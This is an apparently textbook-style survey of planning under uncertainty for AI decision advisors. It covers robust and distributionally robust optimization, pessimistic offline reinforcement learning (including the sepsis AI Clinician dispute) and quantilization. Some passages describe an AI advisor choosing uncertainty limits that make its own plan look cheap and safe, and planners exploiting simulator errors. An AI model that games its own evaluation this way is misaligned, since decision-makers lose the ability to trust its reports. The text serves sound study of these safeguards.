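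PILOT4, a planning problem from NETLIB, a public library of linear optimization problems, has the same weakness. It has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, one of which requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In Ben-Tal and colleagues' figures, seven terms with uncertain coefficients add up to about −104,935 at the optimum, and one term with an exact coefficient adds 104,958, so the sum just meets the requirement. But if the seven coefficients are each off by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the sum drops by 105, which violates the constraint by about 450% of the required value. (The 2002 survey prints the error as 0.01%, but the coefficients give 450% only at 0.1%.) With random errors of up to 0.1%, the plan broke the constraint half the time, and in 18% of trials it missed by more than 150%.

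In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) examined 90 NETLIB problems. Random errors of 0.01% in the data made 13 of the 90 optimal plans violate some constraint by more than 50%. Robust plans that could withstand errors of 0.1% had objective values less than 1% worse than the ordinary optimum in every problem.

A robust plan can also guard against something the original problem left out, if someone thinks to add it. The 2002 survey describes a frame of thin bars, built out from a wall and designed to be as stiff as possible under one expected load. A different load, only 1% as large, made the frame give 17 times as much as the expected load did. The researchers then added small loads of up to 10% of the expected load, acting anywhere on the frame. The worst combination made the ordinary frame give more than 3,360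 times as much as it did under the expected load alone. A robust frame gave 1.003 times as much by the same measure, and was only 0.2% less stiff than the ordinary frame under the expected load.

### When no formula gives the worst case

When the limits are linear, the robust problem is about as easy to solve as the ordinary one. It stays linear with interval and budgeted sets, and an ellipsoidal set makes it slightly harder, though standard software can still solve it. When the limits are nonlinear, the worst case can be very hard to compute. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski give cautious approximations for several such problems. In their test for quadratic limits with interval errors, every plan that passes meets the limits for all errors in the set. Some sound plans may not pass, but only those that would fail if the errors were π/2 (about 1.57) times as large.

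An AI advisor that uses a neural network as its simulator usually has no such approximation. It has to search for bad cases by trying many values of ζ, and any bad case it misses makes the plan look safer than it is. The planner then tends to favour plans whose worst cases are hard to find, which is another instance of the optimizer's curse. A sensible precaution is to run a second, longer search on the final plan alone, using a different search method.

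### Uncertain probabilities

An uncertainty set of values treats a mild flood and a catastrophic one alike, provided that both are in the set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) explain that this can make plans too cautious to be useful, and survey an alternative that keeps the probabilities but doesn't trust them fully. The planner works with an ambiguity set, which is a set of probability distributions, and minimizes the expected loss under the worst distribution in it:

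minimize over x the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(x, Z)].

Z stands for the uncertain outcomes, 𝒫 is the ambiguity set, and E_P is the average under distribution P.

The oldest kind of ambiguity set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. Herbert Scarf used it for stock planning in 1958. Suppose one village needs 100 kits on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and the depot reserves 120 for it. If the need is normally distributed, the expected shortage is 1.7 kits. But if the village needs 92 kits with probability 85% and 148 with probability 15%, the mean and standard deviation are the same and the expected shortage is 4.1. No other distribution with that mean and standard deviation gives a larger expected shortage, so a planner that knows only those two figures has to assume 4.1. More records will not help much, because the set would still contain many implausible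 distributions even if the planner knew the mean and variance exactly.

A newer kind of set includes every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of the past records. One common measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average amount the outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. With a radius of 5 kits, the worst distribution might add 5 kits to every past record or 50 kits to a tenth of them. If each extra kit needed adds at most 2 to the cost, the worst expected cost is at most 10 above the average cost over the records.

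The choice of measure matters for rare events. Another popular measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in its usual form lets the planner change only the weights of events already in the records. If the worst recorded flood closed three roads, the planner never considers one that closes four.

### Choosing the radius

The radius can be chosen so that the set contains the true distribution with probability 95%. Then, with at least that probability, the true expected loss of the chosen plan is no higher than the worst-case figure the planner reports. Kuhn and colleagues show that this guarantee covers every possible plan at once, so it still holds when the planner picks the best-scoring plan from a million. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, calculated for a single plan, no longer has 95% coverage when the plan is selected this way.

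Shrinking the set without losing the guarantee takes a lot of data. For a Wasserstein set with d > 2 uncertain quantities, the radius that the guarantee requires shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of records. Halving the radius takes 2^d times as many records, which is 8 times as many for three quantities and 1,024 times as many for ten. An agency with 50 flood records and ten uncertain quantities would need 51,200 records to halve it. This rate is essentially the best possible for a set that has to contain the true distribution.

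Planners can do better by requiring only a bound on the loss of the plans under consideration, rather than a set that contains the true distribution. In many problems, a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N is enough for this. Kuhn and colleagues explain that if the radius shrinks faster, the caution soon becomes negligible and the planner is in effect using the raw averages, while if it shrinks more slowly, the caution outweighs the sampling error it was meant to cover.

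All these results assume that the records are representative of the conditions the plan will face, and most also assume that the records are independent. If upstream logging has changed how the river floods, fifty old floods are a sample from the wrong distribution, and a radius calculated only from the number of records will not correct for this.

### Stocking a depot

So far the depot has only had to avoid running out, but in practice unused kits also cost money. Bertsimas and Thiele (2006), in *A Robust Optimization Approach to Inventory Theory*, used budgeted sets to balance the two costs. Let D be the forecast of total need, A the largest total error that the set allows, h the cost of an unused kit and p the cost of a missing one. A depot that stocks S kits can lose up to h(S − D + A) through surplus and p(D + A − S) through shortage. Raising S increases the first loss and reduces the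 second, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal:

S = D + A(p − h)/(p + h).

With a forecast of D = 20,000 kits, a maximum error of A = 680, a holding cost of h = 1 per leftover kit and a shortage cost of p = 9 per missing kit, the target is 20,544 kits and the worst possible cost is 1,224. Stocking the forecast amount could cost as much as 6,120. When the depot reorders over many periods, Bertsimas and Thiele let the error budget grow with time, since more forecasts can go wrong over a month than over a week. The planner can then order as if demand were known, using forecasts adjusted in the same way.

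This assumes that the stocking plan doesn't change the need, but if the agency opens a distribution point, people may travel to it from elsewhere. *On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) tests ambiguity sets that depend on the decision in two simulated problems. In the first, a shop sets prices and stock levels for several products, and raising one product's price lowers demand for it and increases demand for similar ones. In the second, a company chooses where to open facilities, and nearby facilities attract more customers.

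Compared with a fixed ambiguity set, the moving set reduced the average cost on new data by up to 11% in the shop problem and 7% in the facility problem. Its cost estimates were also less optimistic. In the shop problem, the gap between the estimated cost and the cost on new data was up to 65% smaller. These are the best cases, and they are probably on the high side because the paper plots the upper end of each confidence interval for the saving. The test also favoured the moving set, because the researchers generated the new demand with the same formula that the set used to link demand to price. A real agency would have to estimate that link. With the moving set, the larger problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve for the shop and 2 to 12 times for the facilities.

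With both methods, including the one that used the moving set, average costs on new data were higher than the planner's worst-case figure. The sets allowed average demand to be off by as much as 50%, but the researchers hadn't sized them to contain the true distribution with a stated probability. An estimate that an advisor calls "robust" may therefore still be too optimistic, and it needs checking on new data like any other.

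### Aiming a proton beam

Proton radiotherapy uses uncertainty sets because the beam's stopping point and the patient's position are both uncertain. X-rays pass through the body, but protons release most of their energy just before they stop. Doctors can therefore place the dose in a tumour and spare the organ behind it if they know where the beam will stop. The planning software estimates this from a scan, and a common allowance for error is about 3.5% of the depth, or about 5 millimetres at the far edge of a tumour 15 centimetres deep. The patient may also lie a few millimetres away from the planned position.

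A simple robust planner might consider nine cases: the plan as intended, a shift of 3 millimetres in each of six directions, and a beam that stops 3.5% too early or too late. It calculates the dose from each candidate plan in all nine cases and penalizes too little dose in the tumour and too much elsewhere. It then chooses the plan whose worst case has the smallest penalty.

Adding a margin around the tumour, the traditional safeguard, doesn't always work, because several beams may deliver uneven doses that are meant to add up to an even one. Suppose one beam treats the left half of a tumour and another the right half, with a sharp boundary between them. If the beams end up 3 millimetres further apart than planned, a strip of tumour 3 millimetres wide gets almost no dose. Like the antenna, this plan is fragile because it relies on separate contributions fitting together exactly. A robust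 planner tends to fade each beam out gradually where they overlap. If the fade takes 30 millimetres, the same error lowers the dose in the overlap by only 10%.

Covering the tumour in all nine cases usually means giving some extra dose to healthy tissue. The plan also does not protect against changes outside those cases. If the patient loses weight or the tumour shrinks during several weeks of treatment, the beam may stop somewhere that none of the nine cases covers. Clinics deal with this by rescanning the patient and making a new plan.

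### Too cautious, arbitrary, and blind beyond the limits

Critics of robust optimization say that preparing for the worst case wastes resources, and with interval sets it often does, as the depot's 4,000 spare kits show. Ellipsoidal and budgeted sets can remove most of the waste, but only if the errors are close to independent. Before accepting a robust plan, the agency can also simulate it alongside the ordinary plan to see how much worse it performs. In the NETLIB problems the robust plans were less than 1% worse, but they only had to withstand errors of 0.1%. Forecasts of need after a flood can easily be off by 20%, and results for 0.1% errors don't show that the loss would stay small when protecting against errors that large.

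Ben-Tal and colleagues defend some of the excess. Engineers designing a railway bridge typically make its parts 30 to 50% stronger than the calculations require, to allow for inaccurate models and rare conditions, and a planner can do the same by enlarging the uncertainty set. They also point out that a 99% guarantee means less to someone who takes a gamble once, such as a worker relying on a pension fund, than to someone who repeats it hundreds of times. The choice between planning for the worst case and planning for the best average is a broader question than how large to make the set.

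A harder objection is that the limits are arbitrary. Nothing in the mathematics says that a village's need can be off by 20 kits but not 25. One reply is to derive the limits from data. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, split the past records into two parts. They use the first to define a centre and a measure of distance from it, and the second to decide how far out the set should reach. If the second part has m records, then with probability 1 − δ the observed share of cases within any given distance differs from the true share by at most

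r = √(ln(2/δ) / 2m).

The planner makes the set large enough to contain the desired share, plus this margin, of the records in the second part. With 100 records and 95% confidence, the margin is 13.6 percentage points, so the planner can't certify that a set covers more than 86.4% of cases. Certifying 99% coverage takes about 18,400 records. A cruder rule needs only 299 fresh records and extends the set to the most extreme of them. The chance that this set covers less than 99% of cases is below 5% (0.99²⁹⁹), but one freak record can make the set very large. Both rules again assume that the future resembles the past.

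Where data are scarce, the planner can show how much the choice of limits affects the plan. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski accept that the size of the errors is usually known only roughly, so little should depend on the exact boundary. The planner can solve the problem again with uncertainty sets half and twice as large. If the recommended plan stays the same, there is no need to argue over 20 or 25 kits. If it changes, the people who know the villages should set the limits.

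The most serious objection is that a robust plan has no guarantee outside its uncertainty set. The researchers designed both robust antennas for errors of 0.1%, and tests showed that they still worked with errors of 2%, but the method did not guarantee this. A planner that optimizes only inside the set does not evaluate how plans perform outside it, so it may choose one that fails completely just beyond the set's limits.

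Chen and colleagues offer a partial remedy. They suppose that a share ε (epsilon) of future cases may follow any pattern at all within the set, while the rest follow the estimated distribution. The worst expected loss inside the set is then

(1 − ε) × average loss + ε × largest loss in the set.

If the average loss is 10, the largest loss is 200 and ε is 5%, the formula gives 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5. A separate bound then covers cases outside the set. Without such limits the formula would often be useless, because an unlimited loss makes the result infinite for any ε above zero. But the bound for cases outside the set depends on an assumption about how extreme they can be, and past records can barely test that assumption.

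### What the advisor has to disclose

To judge a robust plan, a decision-maker needs to see its uncertainty set in units they can check. A field officer can dispute "each village needs between 80 and 120 kits, and the errors are independent", but not "Γ = 34". If the set contains probability distributions, the advisor should state its radius in the same practical terms and identify the records used to choose that radius.

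Decision-makers also need to know who chose the limits and on what evidence. If the AI advisor chose them, it may have picked limits that make its own plan look cheap and safe, even if no one intended that. Decision-makers will answer for a failure outside the limits, so they should approve the limits before seeing which plan comes out best.

When every forecast is right, the robust plan does worse than the ordinary optimum. For the depot, the difference is 680 kits, or 3.4% of the stock. The advisor should also give this difference for at least one smaller and one larger uncertainty set, so that the decision-maker can see how much it would grow with more protection.

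Finally, the advisor should name the nearest point outside the set where the plan fails. To find it, the advisor holds the plan fixed and gradually enlarges the errors, trying both errors in single numbers and errors that move together. The depot plan fails close to the edge of the set. If every village needs 104 kits instead of 100, the total is 20,800 and the depot runs out. Each village is still well within its own range of 80 to 120, but together they are outside the budgeted set, which allows a shared rise of only 3.4 kits per village. The agency can then judge whether one high river could cause such a rise. If the advisor finds the failure point by searching instead of calculating, it should describe it as the nearest one found, because there may be a closer one that the search missed or that the simulator can't represent.

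## Pessimism about plans the data do not cover

Someone has to specify how wrong each of a robust planner's numbers could be. When a planner learns from past cases, the records can supply much of that information. If an agency has sent 100 trucks along one road and one along another, it knows far more about the first. A pessimistic planner scores each plan by a cautious lower estimate, which drops further when there are fewer records to base it on.

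Pessimism is a common safeguard in offline reinforcement learning, which learns a policy from records of what people did and what happened next, instead of by trial and error. This method suits hospitals and relief agencies, which keep such records but can't experiment freely. The learned policy can be better than anything in the records because it can combine good decisions from different cases, but the planner has to guess the results of actions that nobody took.

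### Why plain averages favour rarely tried actions

Suppose the relief agency has used its main road 100 times, with an average score of 60, and has used each of ten mountain tracks once. Scores vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 20. The road's true value is 60 and every track's is 50. An average over N trips has a standard error of 20/√N, which is 2 for the road and 20 for each track. The highest-scoring track will have an expected score of about 81, and a planner that picks the highest average will choose a track 97% of the time.

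*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this problem spurious correlation. It is the optimizer's curse again, made worse because the records cover some plans better than others.

The remedy is to rank actions by a lower confidence bound:

average score − c × standard error.

The number c sets how cautious the planner is. The table shows its effect on the choice of route.

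| c | Main road | Track that scored 81 | Chance of choosing some track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 81 | 97% |
| 1 | 58 | 61 | 57% |
| 2 | 56 | 41 | 10% |
| 3 | 54 | 21 | 1% |

Smith and Winkler's correction would also lower the tracks' ratings, but it requires an estimate of how good such routes usually are, whereas the lower bound requires only the size of the error.

For a plan with several steps, Jin and colleagues work backwards. They estimate the value of each action at the last step, subtract its penalty and keep the best result for each situation. They then use those reduced values to score the actions at the step before. An early action therefore scores lower if it leads to situations with few records, even if the action itself has many.

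### Why only the best plan needs good coverage

Jin and colleagues proved a limit on how much a pessimistic planner can lose. Write Γ(s, a) for the penalty on action a in situation s, and suppose that every penalty is at least as large as the error in the estimate it applies to. The true value of the chosen policy then falls short of the best policy's by at most

2 × the sum of Γ(s, a) over the steps of the best policy,

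averaged over the situations that the best policy would meet. Penalties on all other policies drop out of the formula.

The chosen plan's true value is below the best plan's by at most twice the best plan's penalty. The chosen plan is worth at least its penalized score, because the penalty is at least as large as any overestimate. That score is at least as high as the best plan's penalized score, because the planner picks the plan with the highest one. The best plan's estimate may be too low by as much as its penalty, and the planner then subtracts the penalty, so the best plan's penalized score is below its true value by at most twice the penalty.

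With c = 3, the penalties in the road example cover all eleven errors about 97% of the time. When they do, the loss is at most 12 points, twice the road's penalty of 6. A planner that ranks by plain averages has no such protection. With a thousand tracks, a c of about 4 would give similar protection and raise the limit only to 16.

Earlier guarantees usually required records of every action in every situation, which hospitals and relief agencies never have. Jin and colleagues' method only needs records that cover what the best policy would do. In the linear models they study, the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of recorded cases, and no method can do much better in the worst case. A later review, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025), adds that the difficulty depends on how much outcomes vary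 by chance along the best policy's path.

The theorem has two conditions that matter in practice. The penalties must cover the errors, and the records must be what Jin and colleagues call compliant, meaning that an outcome depends on the recorded situation and action in the same way as it will when the planner acts.

### Penalties and stopping rules inside a learned simulator

In 2020, two research groups applied the same idea to planners that search inside a learned simulator. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward r for each simulated step with

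r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u is an estimate of the simulator's error for that step and λ (lambda) is the weight of the penalty. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalized score can't exceed its real value.

The λ that guarantees this can be very large, because an error in one step can affect every later step. If each step earns at most 1 and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.99, the general formula gives λ = 99. Even a u of 0.01 would then subtract 0.99 from a step's reward. Yu and colleagues therefore let the user choose λ.

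Yu and colleagues estimated u with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately on the same records. Each network predicts the next state and how widely the result might vary, and u is the largest variation that any network predicts. The researchers acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

A penalized planner can still do things that are not in the records. In one test, the records showed a simulated two-legged cheetah running, and the planner had to make it jump as well. It scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded run and 2,971 for a planner with no penalty. In another, a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle instead of straight ahead. The penalized planner scored 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded run and 14 for the planner with no penalty.

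Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, used a stopping rule instead of a gradual penalty. They also trained an ensemble, and treated a step as unknown if any two networks' predictions differed by more than a set threshold. An unknown step sends the simulated run to a halt state, where it receives a bad reward forever, so the planner learns to avoid such steps. A gradual penalty would let a convoy cross one poorly known stretch to reach a good road, but a stopping rule ends the simulated run at that stretch, before the convoy can reach the road.

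Without the halt state, the planner's real performance often rose at first and then collapsed after a few hundred rounds of improvement. With it, real performance rose almost steadily, and the score in the simulator never went far above the real one. Performance still depended on the quality of the records. For a simulated one-legged hopper, the learned policy scored 3,642 with records from a partly trained controller and 2,354 with records of random movements. Kidambi and colleagues proved that if the records miss enough of what the best policy does, no offline method can guarantee performance close to that policy's.

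Both methods are now mainly starting points for newer ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts the gradual penalty for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the stopping rule but gives a stopped run zero reward from then on instead of a large negative reward, which deters the planner only if continuing would have earned a positive reward. In a 2025 comparison on a standard set of 12 simulated walking tasks, MOPO averaged 70.3 and the best pessimistic successor averaged 83.6, on a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is expert performance.

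### Learning to treat sepsis from patient records

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs. Doctors give fluids through a drip and add drugs called vasopressors to raise blood pressure if it stays too low. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40% of patients with septic shock, the most severe form, die in hospital, and that doctors still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

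In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn that balance from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They divided each patient's treatment into four-hour steps and sorted the patient's condition at each step into one of 750 groups, using 48 variables such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. At each step, their system chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Its reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died.

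To build in some caution, the designers limited the system to treatments that doctors had used fairly often and dropped transitions that appeared fewer than five times. They also built 500 versions and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest 95% lower bound. The highest of 500 such bounds is no longer a true 95% bound, but the team then tested the chosen version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units.

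In that test, the estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid on average than doctors had given, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for doctors. Mortality was lowest among patients who received doses close to the recommended ones.

The estimate of 84.5 is hard to believe. With +100 for survival and −100 for death, it corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, or even lower after allowing for the slight discount on later outcomes. That is about half the 16.4% death rate in these hospitals, and a claim of such a large reduction needs strong evidence. Komorowski and colleagues themselves point out that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, and that cutting mortality by even a small percentage would save tens of thousands of lives a year.

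### The dispute over the evaluation

The AI Clinician treated no patients in the study, so the team had to estimate its value from patients whom doctors had treated. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the system would have advised. For this estimate, the team assumed that the system follows its own advice 99% of the time and picks among the other 24 options the remaining 1%. If it picks evenly among them, a single four-hour step in which the doctors did something else cuts a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

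The result may therefore depend on only a few patients. A typical record has about 14 steps. If doctors had agreed with the system half the time, independently at each step, they would have agreed at every step for only about one patient in 16,000, or about five of the 79,073. The real number is probably higher, because agreement tends to cluster in the same patients, but the effective sample is still much smaller than the number of admissions.

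Jeter and colleagues challenged the result in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). In their similar analysis, a policy of giving no drugs at all usually scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that this comparison counts only patients who received no drugs, and that those patients were the healthiest. They argue that the same bias can't explain their own result, since the AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than doctors do.

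The reply refutes the simplest form of the objection, that the system scores well by withholding treatment. It also confirms that a policy can score well because of which patients the evaluation counts. But it doesn't show that the patients whose treatment matched the AI Clinician's advice were as ill as the others.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps, because blood pressure can drop dangerously within minutes. Komorowski and colleagues agree that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data. They object that Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, so their attempt is weak evidence about whether the original result can be reproduced. Komorowski and colleagues also say that the AI Clinician was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. In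 January 2019 they had joined Gottesman and others in publishing guidelines for using reinforcement learning in health care.

### What pessimism would have caught

A lower confidence bound would have improved on the five-case rule. In 237 of the 750 patient groups, nearly a third, the AI Clinician recommended a treatment that doctors had chosen 5% of the time or less. A group of average size contains about 260 recorded decisions, so 5% is about 13. If the true death rate is 20%, an average over 13 patients has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Once a treatment had passed the five-case rule, the AI Clinician used such averages without adjusting for their uncertainty. A pessimistic planner would have rated these treatments lower and more often preferred one with more recorded cases.

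Pessimism would not have caught errors caused by information missing from the records. The most serious omission is a doctor's unrecorded reason for choosing a treatment. Suppose 2,000 patients look identical in the records, but at the bedside half look fairly well and have a 10% risk of death, while the other half look very ill and have a 40% risk. Suppose also that a drug has no effect on survival, and doctors give it to 20% of the healthier-looking half and 80% of the sicker-looking half.

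| | Looked well | Looked very ill | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Received the drug | 200 | 800 | 20 + 320 | 34% |
| Did not receive it | 800 | 200 | 80 + 80 | 16% |

A drug with no effect on survival appears to double the death rate. Each rate comes from 1,000 patients and has a standard error of at most 1.5 percentage points, so using a lower confidence bound barely changes the comparison. More records would shrink the penalty and make the planner more confident in the wrong answer. The records violate the theorem's second condition, because who received the drug depended on something that also affected survival.

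Bias can also make a treatment look better than it is, as when doctors give it mainly to patients they expect to recover. This is one reason the low mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's is weak evidence for its recommendations. Doctors and the system may agree most often on the easy cases. The designers did address one known source of this bias by excluding patients whose doctors appeared to have stopped treatment because it was futile.

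A penalty for sparse data would not have fixed two other problems. Within each of the 750 groups, patients may need different treatment. The system also used some laboratory results as soon as the sample was taken, before a doctor would have had them.

Later studies have not removed the main doubt. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also recommended vasopressors in the first two hours for more patients than received them (14.1% versus 10.7%). Mortality was again mostly lower when the doctors' treatment was close to the model's. But both models learned from doctors' records and may share the same hidden bias. A 2025 reinforcement learning study in the medical journal *JAMA* examined when to start vasopressin, another vasopressor. Any such study has to account for why doctors started the drug when they did. A randomized trial avoids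 this problem because treatment is assigned by chance.

### Setting the penalty without trials

Even when the records contain every reason that mattered, the penalty may be too small where the planner needs it, because networks trained on the same records can share the same errors. In the dosing example from Bastani and colleagues, an ensemble of straight lines would all give the same prediction for the full dose, so the penalty would be zero. A wide search will also favour plans whose uncertainty the ensemble underestimates.

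The original MOPO penalty also fails to separate randomness in the outcome from lack of knowledge about it, because it measures how widely each network predicts the outcome will vary. An action with thousands of records and a naturally variable result can receive a larger penalty than an action that nobody has tried. MOReL's measure, the disagreement between networks, is closer to what a pessimistic planner needs. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that other researchers have since tried several other penalties in MOPO.

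The weight of the penalty is just as hard to set. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tested penalties of different sizes on the same planner. On one set of hopper records, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. Across all 12 walking tasks, the average score was 80.1 with no penalty, 80.4 with a weight of 0.2 and 57.4 with a weight of 5. Heavy penalties did the most harm when the recorded behaviour was poor.

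Ni and colleagues say that researchers in this field commonly choose such settings by running the finished policy in the task's actual environment and keeping the best result. That environment is a computer game or a physics simulation, so a failed trial harms no one. A hospital can't try five penalty weights on its patients, so published scores overstate what a hospital or relief agency should expect from the same method.

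Too much caution can also stop a planner from matching good practice that is already in its records. In Yu and colleagues' tests on one set of hopper records that mixed expert runs with weaker ones, copying the recorded behaviour scored 111.9, while MOPO scored 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also warns that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the records include it.

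Caution can keep people doing what they already do. A pessimistic planner avoids actions with few records, so people who follow its advice don't try those actions and add few new records. If one of the mountain tracks were worth 90, the agency might never find out.

### Averaging over plausible simulators

Ni and colleagues argue that a planner often doesn't need the penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, trains 100 simulators on the same records, treats each as a possible version of reality, and looks for the policy with the best average result across all of them. The policy has a memory, so it can adjust its actions as their results show which simulator is closest to reality.

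The NEUBAY paper illustrates the difference with a choice between two options over 100 rounds. In the records, the first option gives a reward half the time, and there is no data on the second. A planner with a large enough penalty always picks the first. NEUBAY tries the second for a while and keeps choosing it if it does better. This loses a little reward if the second option is worse and gains much more if it is better.

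That advantage depends on being able to try again. Suppose the second option's chance of succeeding could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. For a single round, both options have an expected value of 0.5, which gives no reason to prefer the unknown one. Over many rounds, a planner that finds out which is better and sticks to it averages close to 0.625 per round. A warehouse that reorders every week can benefit from this, but a doctor with one critically ill patient usually can't, and neither can an agency with one chance to evacuate a town.

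Ni and colleagues compared NEUBAY with pessimistic methods on 33 datasets. The second column of scores is for the pessimistic method with the best average in each group. For the last two groups, that choice is limited to methods that use a learned simulator.

| Tasks | Averaging (NEUBAY) | Best pessimistic method |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, D4RL collection (12 sets) | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking, NeoRL collection (9 sets) | 64.7 | 73.3 |
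| Handling objects with a robot arm (6 sets) | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Finding the way through a maze (6 sets) | 28.8 | 64.9 |

The pessimistic methods have a higher average than NEUBAY in every group, and by a wide margin in the mazes. But NEUBAY beat all previous methods on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant. Its results depended heavily on the type of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 7 datasets with middling behaviour and moderate coverage, 5 of the 11 with poor behaviour, and only 3 of the 15 with middling behaviour and narrow coverage.

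NEUBAY also has a safeguard, which ends a simulated run when the simulators disagree more than they do anywhere in the records. So these results support replacing the penalty in some cases, but not trusting a simulator far outside its data. For a one-off, high-stakes plan based on a narrow set of past cases, they favour keeping the penalty.

Another way to avoid excessive caution is to collect the missing records. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) study planning for self-driving cars, where records of competent driving contain so few mistakes that a planner can't learn from them what follows a mistake. They let poorly trained drivers fail in a driving simulator, and an expert system labelled each moment with what the car should have done. This gave the planner examples of dangerous situations before it drove. A relief agency could do something similar by sending a lightly loaded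 truck along a mountain track in good weather, and it would learn more from the trip than from any adjustment to the penalty.

### What the advisor should disclose

A pessimistic score does not show why it is pessimistic, so the advisor should also report how well past data cover the plan. It should give the number of similar past cases for each important step and name the step with the fewest. "The main road has 100 past trips and the river ferry has 2" is more useful than an average over the whole plan. The advisor should also say what it knows about why people chose those actions. If drivers used the ferry only when the river was low, its good record is weak evidence about how it would do in a flood.

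The advisor should report the penalty in the same units as the score. In the road example with c = 2, it would report that the main road scored 60, lost 4 for uncertainty and ended at 56. It should also state who chose c and whether anyone tested that choice. It can also give the value of c at which the recommendation would change. Here the track that scored 81 would rank above the road if c were below about 1.2, so a decision-maker who thinks the advisor is too cautious can see how much less cautious it would have to be to recommend the track.

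Finally, the advisor should describe the plan with the highest score before penalties, even though it rejected that plan. The decision-maker needs to know that a track scored 81, that this figure comes from one trip and that the penalty reduced it to 41. Nine more trips would cut the standard error from 20 to about 6. If there is time, the agency can send its main convoy by road and a few trucks by the track to find out whether the track is better.

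## Quantilization and staying close to past practice

Robust optimization and pessimism both require an estimate of how wrong the simulator could be. Quantilization instead starts from plans people already trust. The planner ranks them by simulated score and picks one at random from the top few, rather than searching all possible plans for the highest score.

Jessica Taylor proposed the method in 2015 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, and presented it at a workshop in 2016. It requires a base distribution, which gives each possible plan a probability. MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement of the work, suggests basing this on how likely a person would be to choose each plan. A relief agency could then proceed in four steps:

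1. Collect the plans that its dispatchers made in past floods, or train a model to write similar ones.
2. Draw 100 plans from this collection and score each in the simulator.
3. Keep the 10 with the highest scores, so that the fraction q is 0.1.
4. Pick one of the 10 at random.

With q = 1, the quantilizer copies past practice. As q approaches 0, its choice approaches the highest-scoring plan that past practice could produce. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls stopping in between "optimizing less hard" and illustrates its appeal with a heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely to be safe, whereas a search for the most extreme apple might find only bad ones.

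### The limit on hidden costs

Write D(a) for the probability of plan a under past practice and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The plans in the top fraction q had a combined probability of q, and the quantilizer scales them up until they add to 1. That multiplies each of them by 1/q, and every plan below the cut-off drops to 0. So for every plan,

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the plan's hidden cost, the amount by which the simulator overrates it, and suppose for the moment that this is never negative. If hidden costs average k under past practice, then under the quantilizer they average

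Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ D(a)c(a)/q = k/q.

A quantilizer limits the risk from plans with hidden harms, even when nobody knows which plans those are. If dispatchers would make a particular flawed plan once in a million floods, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it at most once in 100,000. An ordinary planner that rates the same plan highest recommends it every time.

Staying close to past practice means accepting a lower simulated score. Suppose the scores of past plans follow a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and the simulator overrates them by 2 points on average, so k = 2.

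| q | Average simulated score | Largest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying) | 60.0 | 2 | 58.0 |
| 0.5 | 68.0 | 4 | 64.0 |
| 0.1 | 77.5 | 20 | 57.5 |
| 0.01 | 86.7 | 200 | −113.3 |

The best guarantee here is 64.9, at a q of about 0.3. If k were only 0.5, the best q would be about 0.1 and the guarantee would be 72.5. Both figures are worst cases, reached only if all the hidden costs lie in the top fraction. If the hidden costs are unrelated to the score, they average 2 points at every q.

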